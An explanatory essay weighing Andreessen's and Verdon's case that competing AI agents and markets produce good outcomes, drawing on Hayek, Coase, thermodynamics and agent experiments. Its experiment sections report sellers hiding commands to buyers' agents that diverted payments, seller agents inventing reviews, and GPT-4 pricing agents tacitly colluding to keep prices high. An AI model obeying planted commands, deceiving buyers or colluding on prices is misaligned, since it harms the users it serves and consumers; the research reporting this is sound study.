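# Would competition among AI agents turn out well? Andreessen, Verdon and their critics

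## What do Andreessen and Verdon claim about competing AIs?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, such as buying, selling or negotiating for a user. When both sides of a deal use agents, how each user fares depends on what both agents do. Marc Andreessen, an American investor, and Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist, are two of the best-known defenders of the view that many competing AI systems, with markets largely in charge, will produce good results. Their critics answer that competition can drive everyone to an outcome nobody wants.

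Andreessen created Mosaic, the first widely used web browser, and co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z (Shin, *Fortune*, 2023). Verdon earned a doctorate in quantum machine learning, worked on quantum computing at Google and then founded Extropic, which designs chips for AI. Writing anonymously on Twitter (now X) as "Beff Jezos", he also helped start effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that began online in 2022 and wants technology and AI to advance as fast as possible. *Forbes* revealed his identity in December 2023. Extropic had raised about $14 million in seed funding, according to the introduction to Reason's 2024 interview, *Guillaume Verdon*.

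Andreessen and Verdon both have a financial stake in the question. That does not make their arguments wrong, but it is relevant to Andreessen's charge that people who warn about AI for a living are in it for the pay.

### The three texts

Verdon posted the earliest text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, in July 2022. He wrote it with another founder of the movement, who goes by bayeslord and was still anonymous when Verdon discussed their manifesto on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*).

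Verdon and bayeslord start from a hypothesis by the physicist Jeremy England, called dissipative adaptation, that matter with a supply of energy tends towards forms that absorb and use up more of it. They take life to be one such form, and intelligence to be life's way of finding more resources. In their view, companies and states are larger organisms, each containing many people, and they compete under capitalism. They conclude that capitalism is itself a form of intelligence, and that markets with plenty of variety discover useful things better than any central controller. A controller, they argue, works from crude models and outdated information, and whoever corrupts the top of the hierarchy controls all of it. They say little about AI itself. They want new technologies left to the free market, and they expect higher intelligence to spread because it gives an advantage to whoever has it.

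Andreessen (2023) wrote *Why AI Will Save the World*, which a16z published on 6 June 2023, to answer people who fear AI. He defines AI as a computer program like any other, owned and controlled by people. He writes that it "doesn't have goals" and will no more come alive than a toaster will. The competition he defends is among companies. He argues that the owner of a new technology makes the most money by selling it to as many people as possible, so AI companies in a free market "will compete furiously" to lower the price until everyone has it. Customers then end up with most of the value. The threat he sees is that large AI companies could form a cartel, using inflated fears to obtain regulation that shuts out their rivals.

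Andreessen therefore argues that AI companies should build as fast as they can, with no state protection for big companies and no state help for startups. Open-source AI, which anyone can download, run and change, should, he says, face no regulatory barriers. He accepts that AI will make it easier for criminals and hostile states to do harm, and he relies on existing criminal law and on governments working with companies to build defences. He also wants American and Western AI to reach "absolute global dominance" ahead of China, rather than a balance of power between them.

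In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published four months later, Andreessen (2023) extends the case from AI to technology and markets in general. He relies on the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that no central planner can gather the scattered facts needed to run an economy. He calls the market "a form of intelligence", the same phrase Verdon and bayeslord had used for capitalism, and writes, "We believe in competition, because we believe in evolution." He argues that markets and technology drive each other's growth without end, and calls this the techno-capital machine, a term he takes from the philosopher Nick Land. The manifesto ends with a list of "patron saints" that starts with @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord and includes Hayek and Land further down.

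Andreessen may share less of the e/acc outlook than that list suggests. In a live audio discussion with both founders earlier in 2023, he said he was not sure he was a full effective accelerationist, according to typed notes titled *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*. He said he wanted faster progress because growth has been too slow since the 1970s and because politics turns into a fight over who gets what when the economy stands still. Verdon told him he had nailed it, although Andreessen had not mentioned physics.

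### From companies to agents

Andreessen writes very little in his two essays about AI agents dealing with one another. The competition he describes is between AI companies and, when he turns to China, between nations. He does predict an AI assistant for every person, scientist, chief executive and government official. Those assistants would presumably negotiate with one another constantly, but he does not discuss this. Applying his case to markets of agents therefore extends it, and he might not accept every detail of the extension.

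Still, the extension is natural. If the risk of losing customers disciplines a human seller, it is fair to ask whether it also disciplines software that sells on a human's behalf. But AI companies could keep cutting their prices, as Andreessen expects, while the agents they sell mislead each other's users. Bad results in agent markets would therefore count against the extension but not against his claim about the companies.

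In late 2023, Verdon said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he wanted a "stable, adversarial equilibrium of powers", and that the priority was to keep the capabilities of different AIs nearly equal. He hopes to do this mainly through open-source models. If they trail the leading companies' models by only a little, he argues, no company can get far enough ahead to dominate the rest.

Verdon's reasoning comes from his earlier work in quantum computing. Because quantum computers are fragile, engineers spread each piece of information over many parts so that damage to one part does not destroy it. Verdon wants to spread power over AI in the same way, since the people who hold it may become corrupt or sell out. His example was OpenAI, where he thought a few board members had nearly brought down the company weeks before the interview.

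By 2026 he had extended the argument to war. Talking to the physicist Stephen Hsu on the podcast Manifold, he warned of a future in which each country has a singleton, meaning a single AI that no rival inside the country can check. He said competing singletons could start large wars, while many decentralised AIs would have no incentive to clash on that scale. He also described capitalism as a way of turning self-interest into "emergent altruism", in which each party behaves altruistically because its own survival depends on it.

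Verdon offered no model or historical case for his claim about war, so it is best read as a conjecture. But it does show that he disagrees with Andreessen. Verdon thinks the greatest danger is a large gap in AI power between one company or country and another, while Andreessen wants such a gap as long as the West is ahead.

### Two standards of "good"

The two men also differ over what it would mean for competition to turn out well. Andreessen judges it by how humans fare, and looks for falling prices, rising wages and many more people, perhaps 50 billion or more. He insists that the techno-capital machine is not anti-human: "It serves us." On this he disagrees with Land, who supplied the term and whose picture Andreessen had summed up in the audio discussion as one in which people are the machine's slaves.

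Verdon and bayeslord write in their notes that they have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that they do not prefer minds made of living tissue to minds made of silicon. They want civilisation and intelligence to grow, whatever the substrate. On Manifold, Verdon proposed measuring this growth by the amount of free energy a civilisation captures. Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do work. He would use this measure in place of pleasure and pain, which he regards as noisy signals of whether an organism is likely to survive.

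Verdon thinks humans will most likely augment themselves with AI, and he speaks of avoiding needless suffering along the way. But when Hsu brought up someone for whom nothing could make up for the loss of humanity, Verdon did not assure him that humanity would last. He said that humans who stay as they are will "progressively become low fitness and die out". He thinks others may change or merge with machines and some minds will be wholly synthetic, and he is at peace with all of these outcomes.

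Because Verdon and Andreessen measure success differently, their conclusions need different evidence. If an economy of AI agents doubled the energy it captured every decade but employed, fed and consulted almost nobody, it would be a great success measured by captured energy but a catastrophe by Andreessen's standard. Proof that competition makes AI systems grow and improve would therefore strongly support Verdon's conclusion, while Andreessen's would also require evidence that the gains reach people.

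### The sellers' game

A small game shows what the critics fear. Two shops sell similar headphones, and each has an AI agent that describes the goods and answers buyers' questions. Each agent can be honest or exaggerate. If both are honest, the shops split the customers and each earns 3 (say, in thousands of dollars a week). If only one exaggerates, its shop draws customers away and earns 4, while the honest agent's shop earns 1. If both exaggerate, buyers learn to distrust what they read and buy less, and each shop earns 2. The table gives one shop's earnings. Its last row subtracts a penalty of 2 for exaggerating.

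| This shop's agent | Rival is honest | Rival exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 3 | 1 |
| Exaggerates, no penalty | 4 | 2 |
| Exaggerates, penalty of 2 | 2 | 0 |

Without the penalty, a shop earns more if its agent exaggerates, whatever the rival does. If the rival is honest, the shop earns 4 by exaggerating and 3 by being honest. If the rival exaggerates, it earns 2 by exaggerating and 1 by being honest. So both agents exaggerate, and each shop earns 2, when each could have earned 3 if both had been honest. This is an equilibrium, a situation in which no party gains by changing its own behaviour alone.

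An equilibrium can be good or bad for the agents in it, and the one in this game is bad. Verdon uses "equilibrium" differently, to mean a rough equality of strength. The agents in the game are exactly equal, but that doesn't help them escape the bad equilibrium.

In this kind of competition, all parties end up sacrificing something they value. The blogger Scott Alexander calls it Moloch, and others call it a multipolar trap. Here the shops have sacrificed their honesty and a third of their income, and neither has gained an advantage over the other.

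Part of the trouble is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so is missing from its price. When an agent switches from honesty to exaggeration, its own shop earns 1 more and the rival shop, which is not a party to the sale, earns 2 less. A shop that wins customers with better headphones also takes them from its rival, but it gives buyers something in return. Here the headphones are the same, and the shops' joint earnings fall from 6 to 5 when one agent exaggerates and to 4 when both do. Misled buyers also lose, and these figures don't include their losses.

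Each agent in the game only does what its owner asked, which was to earn more. It doesn't have to be malicious, or even have wishes of its own. Andreessen may be right that AI wants nothing, but the trap would work the same way.

With a penalty of 2, a lone exaggerator gets 4 minus 2, which is less than the 3 it would earn by being honest. If the rival exaggerates, exaggerating too yields 0 and staying honest yields 1. Honesty is now the better choice in either case, so both agents choose it and both shops earn 3. Any penalty above 1 would be enough, because exaggerating gains only 1. If a shop pays the penalty of 2 only when it is caught, the penalty works only if the chance of being caught is better than one half.

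Andreessen and Verdon both believe that markets penalize sellers of bad products. Andreessen calls this market discipline. When buyers stop coming, the seller learns and changes or goes out of business. Verdon said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that customers will not buy unreliable AI products, and that independent auditors will appear because customers want proof. This is plausible for headphones, because a buyer discovers the faults within a day and can leave a bad review, but less plausible for a pension or a medical device, whose faults may take years to show. Fridman objected that markets suffer from poor information and manipulation, and Verdon answered that this is why people need freedom of speech and information.

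He also said that whoever deploys an AI system is, or should be, liable for what it does. This concedes more than it seems to, because courts impose liability, just as they impose the criminal sentences on which Andreessen relies. The disagreement with their critics is therefore narrower than the slogans on either side suggest. It is about whether reputation, repeat custom and private auditors can by themselves make exaggeration unprofitable for sellers, or whether someone outside the market has to add to the penalty.

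## Does Hayek's case for markets carry over to AI agents?

An argument about who knows what in an economy underlies both Andreessen's and Verdon's distrust of central control. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) asked how a society can put its resources to good use when no single person knows all the relevant facts.

### The knowledge problem

Hayek granted that a panel of experts may know the science best, but he argued that it lacks knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as an idle machine, a surplus stock that could fill a gap in supply, or a cargo ship about to sail half empty. Statistics don't solve this, because they lump together things whose differences may matter to the decision. The facts also keep changing. Economists call this the knowledge problem.

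Hayek concluded that the person on the spot should decide. That person knows little about the rest of the economy, but prices supply the missing information. In Hayek's example, if a source of tin fails or somebody finds a profitable new use for it, tin becomes more expensive, and its users economise without knowing which of the two happened. Some switch to substitutes, which become scarcer, and the adjustment spreads. Hayek compared the price system to "a system of telecommunications". He did not claim that the adjustments were perfect, and he thought prices conveyed information less well as they became more rigid.

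In "The Use of Knowledge in Society", Hayek argued against running an economy by a single plan, whoever draws it up. He put monopoly halfway between central planning and competition, so the essay is not a defence of a market in which two or three AI companies make most of the decisions.

### A planner that reads everything

In 1945 a ministry learned about the economy from statistical tables. An AI planner could read every order, complaint and sensor, and track differences between two crates of screws that a statistician would have counted as the same. Some of the knowledge that Hayek thought could never reach a central planner could therefore reach one now.

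Verdon and bayeslord anticipated part of this objection in their 2022 notes. They argued that top-down control would fail even with total surveillance, because the controllers would still reason with models simple enough for humans to follow, and an economy is too chaotic for such models. That is a fair point about government ministries, but an AI planner would not be limited to models that humans can follow.

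On Manifold in 2026, Verdon gave a reply that does not depend on human limits. He said that a central AI, however clever, has "a limited throughput" because it can take only so many samples from the world and run only so many calculations. A market has millions of people and companies trying things at once.

A planner could get round much of this limit by running a million copies of itself, one in each warehouse and clinic, and letting each copy decide locally. The copies would need some way to tell one another what was scarce. Hayek thought that even a single mind with all the data would need to give each scarce resource a number showing its importance, so the copies would probably end up exchanging something like prices. But one owner would still control every copy. Hayek's argument therefore supports spreading out decisions better than spreading out ownership. Verdon wants ownership spread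 out, and for that he needs his separate argument about the danger of a singleton.

More computing power also does little to remove people's reasons to mislead a planner. A factory manager who wants more tin will report that the need is urgent. If the manager has to pay for the tin, exaggerating the need costs money. Some facts also don't exist until people choose. Few people, for example, know what they would pay for a quieter flat until they see one. A very capable AI planner could probably do far better than the planners of 1945, but the buyers and sellers in a rival market would have AI too, and it is hard to see why the planner would outperform them.

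Verdon applied this to governments on Manifold, saying that because so few bits of information reach the top, few bits of control should come back down. His example was the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, which makes one choice and leaves the rest to companies. He used to want no centralisation and now thinks some balance is necessary. He still prefers no AI regulation for now, because he thinks every current proposal has the wrong scope and nobody yet understands how the technology works.

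Verdon's rule allows more government action than he does. The penalty that made honesty profitable in the sellers' game is a single number, as is a tax on each ton of carbon, and the official who sets the tax need not know which factories can cut their emissions cheaply. A regulator who told every shop's agent what to write would need a mass of local facts. The knowledge problem is therefore a much weaker objection to a simple general penalty than to detailed instructions, and to oppose such a penalty Verdon has to rely on his claim that it is too early to act.

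### What prices leave out

Hayek's essay is about knowledge. Andreessen adds several claims about who benefits from markets. He says that a sale goes ahead only if both sides expect to gain, and that market discipline corrects bad sellers. He says markets don't require anyone to be kind, and quotes Adam Smith on the butcher, the brewer and the baker, who provide our dinner out of self-interest. He also says that high prices attract entrepreneurs, who then drive them down, and that markets "prevent monopolies and cartels". He asserts most of this without argument. Farrell (2023), in *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet*, counted 113 uses of "we believe" in Andreessen's manifesto and called it a credo.

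The tin example shows where these steps can fail. A can maker can learn from the price that tin is scarce. But if the smelter pays nothing for its smoke, no one can learn from the price that people downwind are coughing. The buyer and seller both gain from the sale, as Andreessen says, but the neighbours are worse off.

Prices also work badly when buyers can't judge quality. Suppose one company spends heavily on making its AI financial adviser careful and another doesn't. If customers can't tell the two advisers apart, they won't pay extra for the careful one, which costs more to run. Competition then drives the more careful company out of the market.

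Andreessen's best number comes from the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that the creators of a technology keep about 2% of the value it produces, leaving about 98% to everyone else. But this is an average over past innovations, whose makers usually had rivals who could copy and undercut them, so an AI company with few rivals might keep much more. The 98% is also a total, which can grow while many people lose. The estimate gives some reason to expect that AI companies won't keep most of the gains if competition stays strong, but it doesn't help much in predicting whether a particular worker will get any of them.

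### Wages and comparative advantage

Andreessen expects workers to gain as well. He argues that pay depends on how much a worker adds to output, and that technology raises pay by making workers more productive. This is plausible when AI helps a person do more, but less so when AI does the work instead.

A clerk who checks four invoices an hour at $5 each earns $20 an hour. If AI can check an invoice equally well for $1, no employer has a reason to pay the clerk more than that, and the clerk's pay for this task falls towards $4 an hour. Andreessen would point out that AI makes other things cheaper too. Suppose half of the clerk's spending goes on things whose prices also fall by four-fifths, and the other half on rent and food, whose prices don't change. What the clerk used to buy for $20 now costs $12, so $4 buys a third of it.

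The clerk can look for other work. Andreessen writes that in a free market, comparative advantage "guarantees high employment regardless of the level of technology". Comparative advantage is the economist David Ricardo's point that even someone who is best at everything gains by buying most things from others, because time spent on one task can't be spent on another.

Suppose an AI system can check 20 invoices or draft 10 contracts in an hour, while a clerk can check 4 invoices or draft 1 contract. AI is better at both, but it gives up half a contract for each invoice it checks, while the clerk gives up only a quarter of one. It makes sense for the clerk to check invoices while AI drafts contracts, so by Ricardo's argument the clerk does have a job.

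It doesn't determine what the job pays. An hour of the clerk's work saves a fifth of an hour of AI time, so an employer will pay the clerk at most a fifth of the hourly price of AI time. If chips are so scarce that companies bid that price up to $200, the clerk can earn up to $40 an hour, twice the old wage. If anyone can rent another AI system for $20 an hour, the limit is $4. If the rental price is $2, the limit is 40 cents, which is not enough to feed the clerk.

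Comparative advantage therefore protects wages only while AI time is expensive. Andreessen wants the reverse. He hopes to make intelligence "too cheap to meter".

Wages could still hold up for other reasons. People may go on wanting human nurses, teachers and musicians, and richer customers could pay them more. If AI does nine-tenths of a job and the last tenth needs a person, that tenth may become very valuable. How much of this work there will be, and how long it will last, are empirical questions that Ricardo's theorem can't settle. Andreessen also says that markets create the wealth to pay for a welfare system that protects the vulnerable, although he rejects a universal basic income because he thinks it would turn people into "zoo animals". Since the market wage might be too low to live on, a country might have to decide to use that wealth to secure its citizens' incomes.

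### Could agents bargain the harm away?

Defenders of markets have a better answer to externalities than anything in Andreessen's two essays. In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that if the law makes clear who has which rights, and bargaining costs nothing, the people who cause a harm and the people who suffer it can strike a deal that leaves both better off. Usually bargaining costs far too much. In 2025 the AI policy researcher Seb Krier proposed that AI agents could do it cheaply on everyone's behalf, and Shahidi and colleagues examined the economics of such agents in *The Coasean Singularity?*

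Suppose the smelter in the earlier example has a legal right to emit smoke, which does $300 of harm a year to each of 1,000 households. A filter would prevent all $300,000 of harm for $100,000 a year. But if meetings and lawyers cost each household $500, nobody will negotiate. If an AI agent can negotiate for $1, each household can pay $100 towards the filter and still be $199 better off. The smelter loses nothing, and no official has to work out how much smoke to allow.

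This is a serious argument, and it extends Hayek's because the agents would put a price on something that had none. Its weakness is that each household does best if the others pay. An agent could falsely report that its owner doesn't mind the smoke, and if enough agents do this, the filter never gets built. Easier negotiation does not remove that temptation, which resembles the one in the sellers' game. The households could agree to be bound by a majority vote, but they would then have set up a small government. Somebody must also enforce the deal, and future generations have no agents to negotiate for them.

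Bargaining by agents should therefore work best when there are few parties and the harm is easy to measure. For example, a student's agent might pay a building site to stay quiet on the morning of an exam. A settlement over carbon emissions looks much harder because it would involve billions of parties. In either case, the agents have to be good at making deals.

### Agents that shop

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated market built at Microsoft. Some agents bought for customers and others sold for restaurants or building contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer might want a plate of crispy flautas at a place with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searched for restaurants, asked them questions, received offers and paid. A purchase counted as a success only if it met every requirement,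 and the researchers scored it by its value to the customer minus the price.

The agents did well when search was easy. Given the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. With ordinary keyword search, the leading companies' models still beat a buyer who chose the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes but couldn't check for parking or music. They did so by asking about such details, which are the kind of local knowledge that Hayek emphasized and that a menu leaves out.

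However, when the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see.

The agents also accepted the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and hardly ever accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times. Markets discipline sellers only when buyers compare offers. These agents mostly didn't, so a restaurant in such a market gains more from replying faster than from offering better food or a lower price.

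Some sellers in the experiment cheated by inventing awards and reviews, warning of food poisoning at rival restaurants, or hiding commands to the buyer's agent in their own descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tricks. GPT-4o and two smaller open models did not, and hidden commands often diverted all of their payments to the cheating seller. Sonnet 4.5 still shopped carelessly in some tests, taking the first offer every time.

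Much stronger models have since replaced these, and a designer could tell an agent to wait for several offers. The simulation also left out reputation. Neither side learned from earlier deals, so a restaurant that cheated had no repeat business to lose, and Andreessen and Verdon count on repeat business. The results are best read as describing a market where reputations have not yet formed or buyers rarely return.

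### Agents that set prices

Pricing experiments do let agents learn from one another, and what they learn is not always good for buyers. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two GPT-4 agents set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. Each agent was told to maximise its firm's long-run profit and could see the other's past prices. The agents could not send messages, and their instructions did not suggest cooperating.

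Prices settled above the competitive level, and with one version of the instructions the firms' joint profits came close to those of a monopoly. When the instructions mentioned that a lower price usually sells more, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. To find out why, Fish and colleagues replaced some agents' notes to themselves with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Those agents then charged substantially more. On average, the agents also answered a rival's price cut with cuts of their own over several rounds, which made undercutting less attractive. The researchers found high prices again when they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2.

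Andreessen's cartels meet and make agreements, but these agents did not need to. They signaled to each other through their prices, so the price system that Hayek admired as a kind of telecommunications system also allowed them to keep prices up.

Yet this collusion breaks down easily. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found that similar agents priced 22% above the competitive level. The markup fell to 10% when one agent gave more weight to future profits than the other, and to 7% when the agents had access to different data. Adding more competing models also broke up the collusion, as did pairing a language model with an older kind of learning algorithm. This fits Verdon's view that variety keeps a market healthy, but pairing a larger model with a smaller one did not help, because the two settled into a leader-follower pattern that kept prices high.

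How a seller sets up its agent can matter as much as which model it uses. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a market where firms sell identical goods and the cheaper seller takes every customer. Older algorithms mostly end up pricing near cost in such a market, sometimes after millions of rounds. Language model agents kept prices high when they chose a price every round and had a full record of their rival's prices. They drove prices down almost to cost when they received only a summary of past results and revised their pricing every 25 or 50 rounds. Of the changes made one at a time in a related market, hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history had the largest effects.

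Bichler and colleagues also found some of the discipline that Andreessen describes. Over 2,000 rounds against four older algorithms, the agents with summaries took 71% to 72% of the profits, mainly by undercutting. When one of the high-priced agents faced an algorithm that always priced a step or two below it, the algorithm took 71% of the profits. After about 200 rounds, the agent abandoned its high price and both prices fell. A single rival can therefore be enough to bring high prices down, provided that it undercuts them rather than following them.

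Companies are already adopting such tools. Fish and colleagues name Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu, and cite research that found markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. The software may simply be better at finding customers who will pay more, so the faster growth doesn't necessarily mean collusion.

Regulators could try to limit what pricing agents see, but rivals can look up any price that buyers can. Regulators could also inspect the agents, but Bichler and colleagues warn that checking the model and its instructions would not be enough, because the outcome depends on what information each seller feeds its agent and how often the agent acts. These facts are scattered among thousands of sellers, so regulators would have a knowledge problem of their own.

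## Do the laws of physics favour good outcomes?

Hayek gave a reason to leave decisions to many people, but he did not claim to know where their competition would lead. Verdon does. He thinks physics pushes matter, life and markets in one direction, towards more intelligence and more captured energy, and that people should help the process along. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, he and bayeslord reach this conclusion roughly as follows:

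1. Matter with a supply of energy rearranges itself to capture more free energy and turn it into entropy.
2. Things that copy themselves are good at this, so evolution is a special case of the same process.
3. Intelligence is a faster special case.
4. Capitalism is another, because it moves resources to the companies and states that are useful to civilisation.
5. A population adapts faster when its members differ more in fitness, meaning how fast something copies itself or spreads relative to its rivals.
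6. Central control suppresses these differences.
7. People should therefore leave competition free and speed it up.

Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of a system would look the same from outside. It goes up, for example, when the concentrated energy in a fuel spreads out as heat.

The argument also needs a premise about value, because its last step recommends something and the earlier steps only describe the world. Verdon and bayeslord supply one when they write that e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe".

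By 2026 Verdon's argument centred on persistence. On Manifold he said that anything that lasts has to predict its surroundings well enough to avoid fatal surprises, an idea he credited to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's work. Because more complex surroundings require more intelligence, and intelligence takes energy, Verdon measures progress on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the energy they capture. In the astronomer Carl Sagan's version, each tenfold rise in power adds 0.1. Humanity, at about 20 trillion watts, scores 0.73, and a civilisation that captured all the Sun's light would score a little over 2. Verdon's advice is to "accelerate or die", because he thinks those who stop adapting will lose out to those who continue.

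### How driven matter adapts

A ball sits in one of many hollows on a bumpy tray. When someone shakes the tray, the ball sometimes picks up enough energy to cross a ridge. It then loses that energy as heat in the next hollow, so it can't use the energy to climb back. The ball picks up more energy in some hollows than in others, depending on how well the rhythm of the shaking suits the hollow. After enough shaking, the ball's position partly reflects how the tray moved.

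England proposed that large collections of particles behave in a similar way. According to *Quantum dissipative adaptation* (2021), his hypothesis is that the states that are most likely and last longest tend to be those the particles reached while absorbing exceptional amounts of work and releasing it as heat.

The mathematics begins with a relation that Gavin Crooks derived in 1999. It compares a path that a system might follow with the same path run backwards, like a film in reverse. If the surroundings have temperature T, then

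chance of the path ÷ chance of the reversed path = e^(Q/kT)

Q is the heat the system gives off along the path, k is Boltzmann's constant, and kT is roughly the energy of a random thermal jolt. For the reversed path, any outside push must also run backwards. A path that gives off 1 kT of heat is 2.7 times as likely as its reversal. At 10 kT the ratio is about 22,000. At 20 kT, roughly the energy a cell gets from breaking down one molecule of its fuel, ATP, the ratio is almost 500 million.

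Verdon said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that configurations of matter that are better at acquiring free energy and giving off heat are "exponentially more likely". The Crooks relation supports this only when comparing a path with its own reversal. A path that gives off 10 kT of heat is about 22,000 times as likely as its reversal, whether the path's own chance is one in two or one in a million. The amount of heat therefore doesn't determine whether the path itself is likely.

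### Why dissipation doesn't settle the outcome

A prediction requires a comparison between different destinations. England rearranged the Crooks relation to make one. If a system could end up in state A or state B, the odds of A over B are the product of three factors:

- **Energy.** This factor is e^((E_B − E_A)/kT), where E is the energy of each state, so it favours the state with less energy.
- **Accessibility.** This is the chance of returning to the start from A, divided by the chance of returning from B. It may seem odd that an easier return makes a state more likely, but a low barrier speeds up travel in both directions.
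- **History.** If all routes to the same state absorb the same amount of work, W, this factor is e^((W_A − W_B)/kT). It favours the state whose formation absorbed more work.

Suppose A and B have the same energy, but the system absorbs and gives off 10 kT more on the way to A than on the way to B. That difference alone would make A 22,000 times as likely as B. But if a return to the starting state is a million times less likely from A than from B, the system is about 45 times as likely to end up in B as in A. Predicting the future from dissipation therefore requires knowing the chances of return, which nobody can calculate for a cell, let alone an economy.

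Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, acknowledged this difficulty. They also showed that high average dissipation does less to raise the odds of reaching a state when dissipation varies widely between the routes to it. A system can waste energy by absorbing and dissipating it in cycles that return the system to where it started. The odds also depend on how many microscopic arrangements the state covers.

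Perunov and colleagues' simplest example behaves as Verdon would expect. A particle sits in the middle of three states in a row, with equal barriers on both sides. An outside force moves the left-hand state and its barrier up and down together. If the barriers are 10 kT high on average, the particle becomes about 27 times as likely to hop left as right. A typical hop to the left gives off about 5 kT of heat, and a hop to the right gives off none. But they deliberately made the chances of return equal, which is rarely the case in real systems.

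Later studies give the idea mixed support. *Quantum dissipative adaptation* found the predicted pattern in a simple quantum system. In *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, Marsh (2022) called the idea "still somewhat controversial". He described a chemical reaction, simulated by England and two colleagues, in which the final states were worse at absorbing work than the states before them. Likewise, a goblet can absorb energy from a singer's note until it shatters, and the shards no longer resonate. *Kinetic asymmetry versus dissipation in the evolution of chemical systems* (2022) found that dissipation does not determine which way single enzymes drift. *Stochastic paths controlling speed and dissipation* (2021) found that, in a model of self-assembly, faster assembly need not give off more heat.

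Researchers still use England's hypothesis. *A Thermodynamic Model for the Emergence of Natural Selection* (2025), for example, builds on it to explain which chains of molecules might have survived before life began. Whether the hypothesis holds depends on the details of each system, but Verdon treats it as a universal law.

Matter also doesn't need to be alive to turn energy into heat. Verdon told Fridman that people are far more efficient at producing heat than a rock of similar mass. That is true if we count the fuel and electricity they use. But a dark 70-kilogram rock in full midday sun gives off roughly 100 watts, about as much as a resting person. Mercury, which has no known life, absorbs at least as much sunlight as Earth and turns it into heat.

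### The cost of making a copy

Verdon's second step, from physics to evolution, needs a link between dissipation and copying. England seemed to have found one in 2013. Suppose a replicator copies itself at rate g and reverts to its original ingredients at rate d. By England's calculation, making each copy must produce entropy of at least ln(g/d), in units of Boltzmann's constant.

Even if this is right, it sets only the minimum energy a replicator must dissipate. A replicator that dissipates more than the minimum doesn't necessarily multiply faster.

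Artemy Kolchinsky went further in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates* (2024), arguing that no such general link between growth and decay can exist. His paper appeared in *The Journal of Chemical Physics*, which had also published England's result.

Suppose a molecule X makes copies of itself from an ingredient A, and single X molecules also fall apart into A at a steady rate. Both reactions can run backwards. X can help another X turn back into A, which Kolchinsky calls uncopying, and A can turn into X unaided. Thermodynamics requires copying to outpace uncopying by the same factor as unaided formation outpaces unaided decay. So if most X molecules that disappear fall apart unaided, most new ones must form unaided rather than by copying, and X is hardly a replicator.

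Real replicators avoid this problem because they decay into something other than their raw materials. A dead bacterium, for example, doesn't turn back into sugar and oxygen. But that makes copying and decay separate processes, and no general law connects their rates.

Kolchinsky illustrated this with the bacterium *E. coli*, of which about one in 2,000 dies per generation. With this death rate, England's formula implies that a bacterium must dissipate at least 7.6 kT to copy itself, less than half of what it gets from one ATP molecule. England estimated that it actually dissipates about 330 billion kT, so biologists can learn almost nothing from the minimum.

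The formula can even fail for some replicators. England had assumed that RNA, a molecule that can copy itself in the laboratory, decays faster than it reverts to its ingredients, and he put decay at about four years per link in the chain. But reversion can take as little as a minute per link when enough of a by-product called pyrophosphate is present.

Kolchinsky accepts the general theory that England used. His argument leaves the three-factor comparison intact but weakens Verdon's claim that evolution is a special case of a thermodynamic preference for dissipation. *A thermodynamic threshold for Darwinian evolution* (Kolchinsky, 2021), an earlier paper, derives a thermodynamic limit on how strongly selection can favour the fitter of two molecular replicators, so in that result thermodynamics constrains evolution rather than driving it.

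### Fisher's theorem

Natural selection works whether or not dissipation drives it, so Verdon could drop the physics and argue from biology alone. For his claim about variety he relies on a theorem by the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher. In its simplest form, it covers a population in which each type has a fixed fitness and its offspring are of the same type. The mean fitness then rises in each generation by the variance divided by the mean. (The variance is the average squared distance from the mean.)

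Fitness here is the number of copies a strategy leaves. If three equally common strategies have fitness 1, 2 and 3, the mean is 2 and the variance is 2/3. After one generation the strategies make up one-sixth, one-third and one-half of the population, and the mean is 2.33. The rise of 0.33 is the variance divided by the original mean, as the theorem predicts.

| Generation | Fitness 1 | Fitness 2 | Fitness 3 | Mean | Variance |
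|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 17% | 33% | 50% | 2.33 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 7% | 29% | 64% | 2.57 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0% | 2% | 98% | 2.98 | 0.02 |

Verdon is right that a population with no variance can't adapt by selection. But the table also shows that selection uses up variance. After ten generations, one strategy has nearly taken over and progress has almost stopped. New inventions and new companies can restore variance. Free markets may be good at producing them, but Fisher's theorem doesn't support that claim.

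On Manifold, Hsu suggested that AI's critics would welcome variety as long as the risk of a disaster for humans stayed very low. Verdon replied that "you can't make that trade", because disruptive innovations come from the same rare, extreme events. Yet people make this trade in medicine all the time. Drug trials keep some harmful drugs off the market and delay some good ones. The delay does real harm, and may sometimes do too much, but innovation goes on. Fisher's theorem gives Verdon little support here, because it describes a population in which a failed strategy dies out and the others carry on, and doesn't cover a failure that kills everyone.

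The theorem also applies to any strategy that spreads, whether or not it does any good. If the strategy with fitness 3 is deceit, deceit grows from a third of the population to 98% in ten generations, and mean fitness rises throughout.

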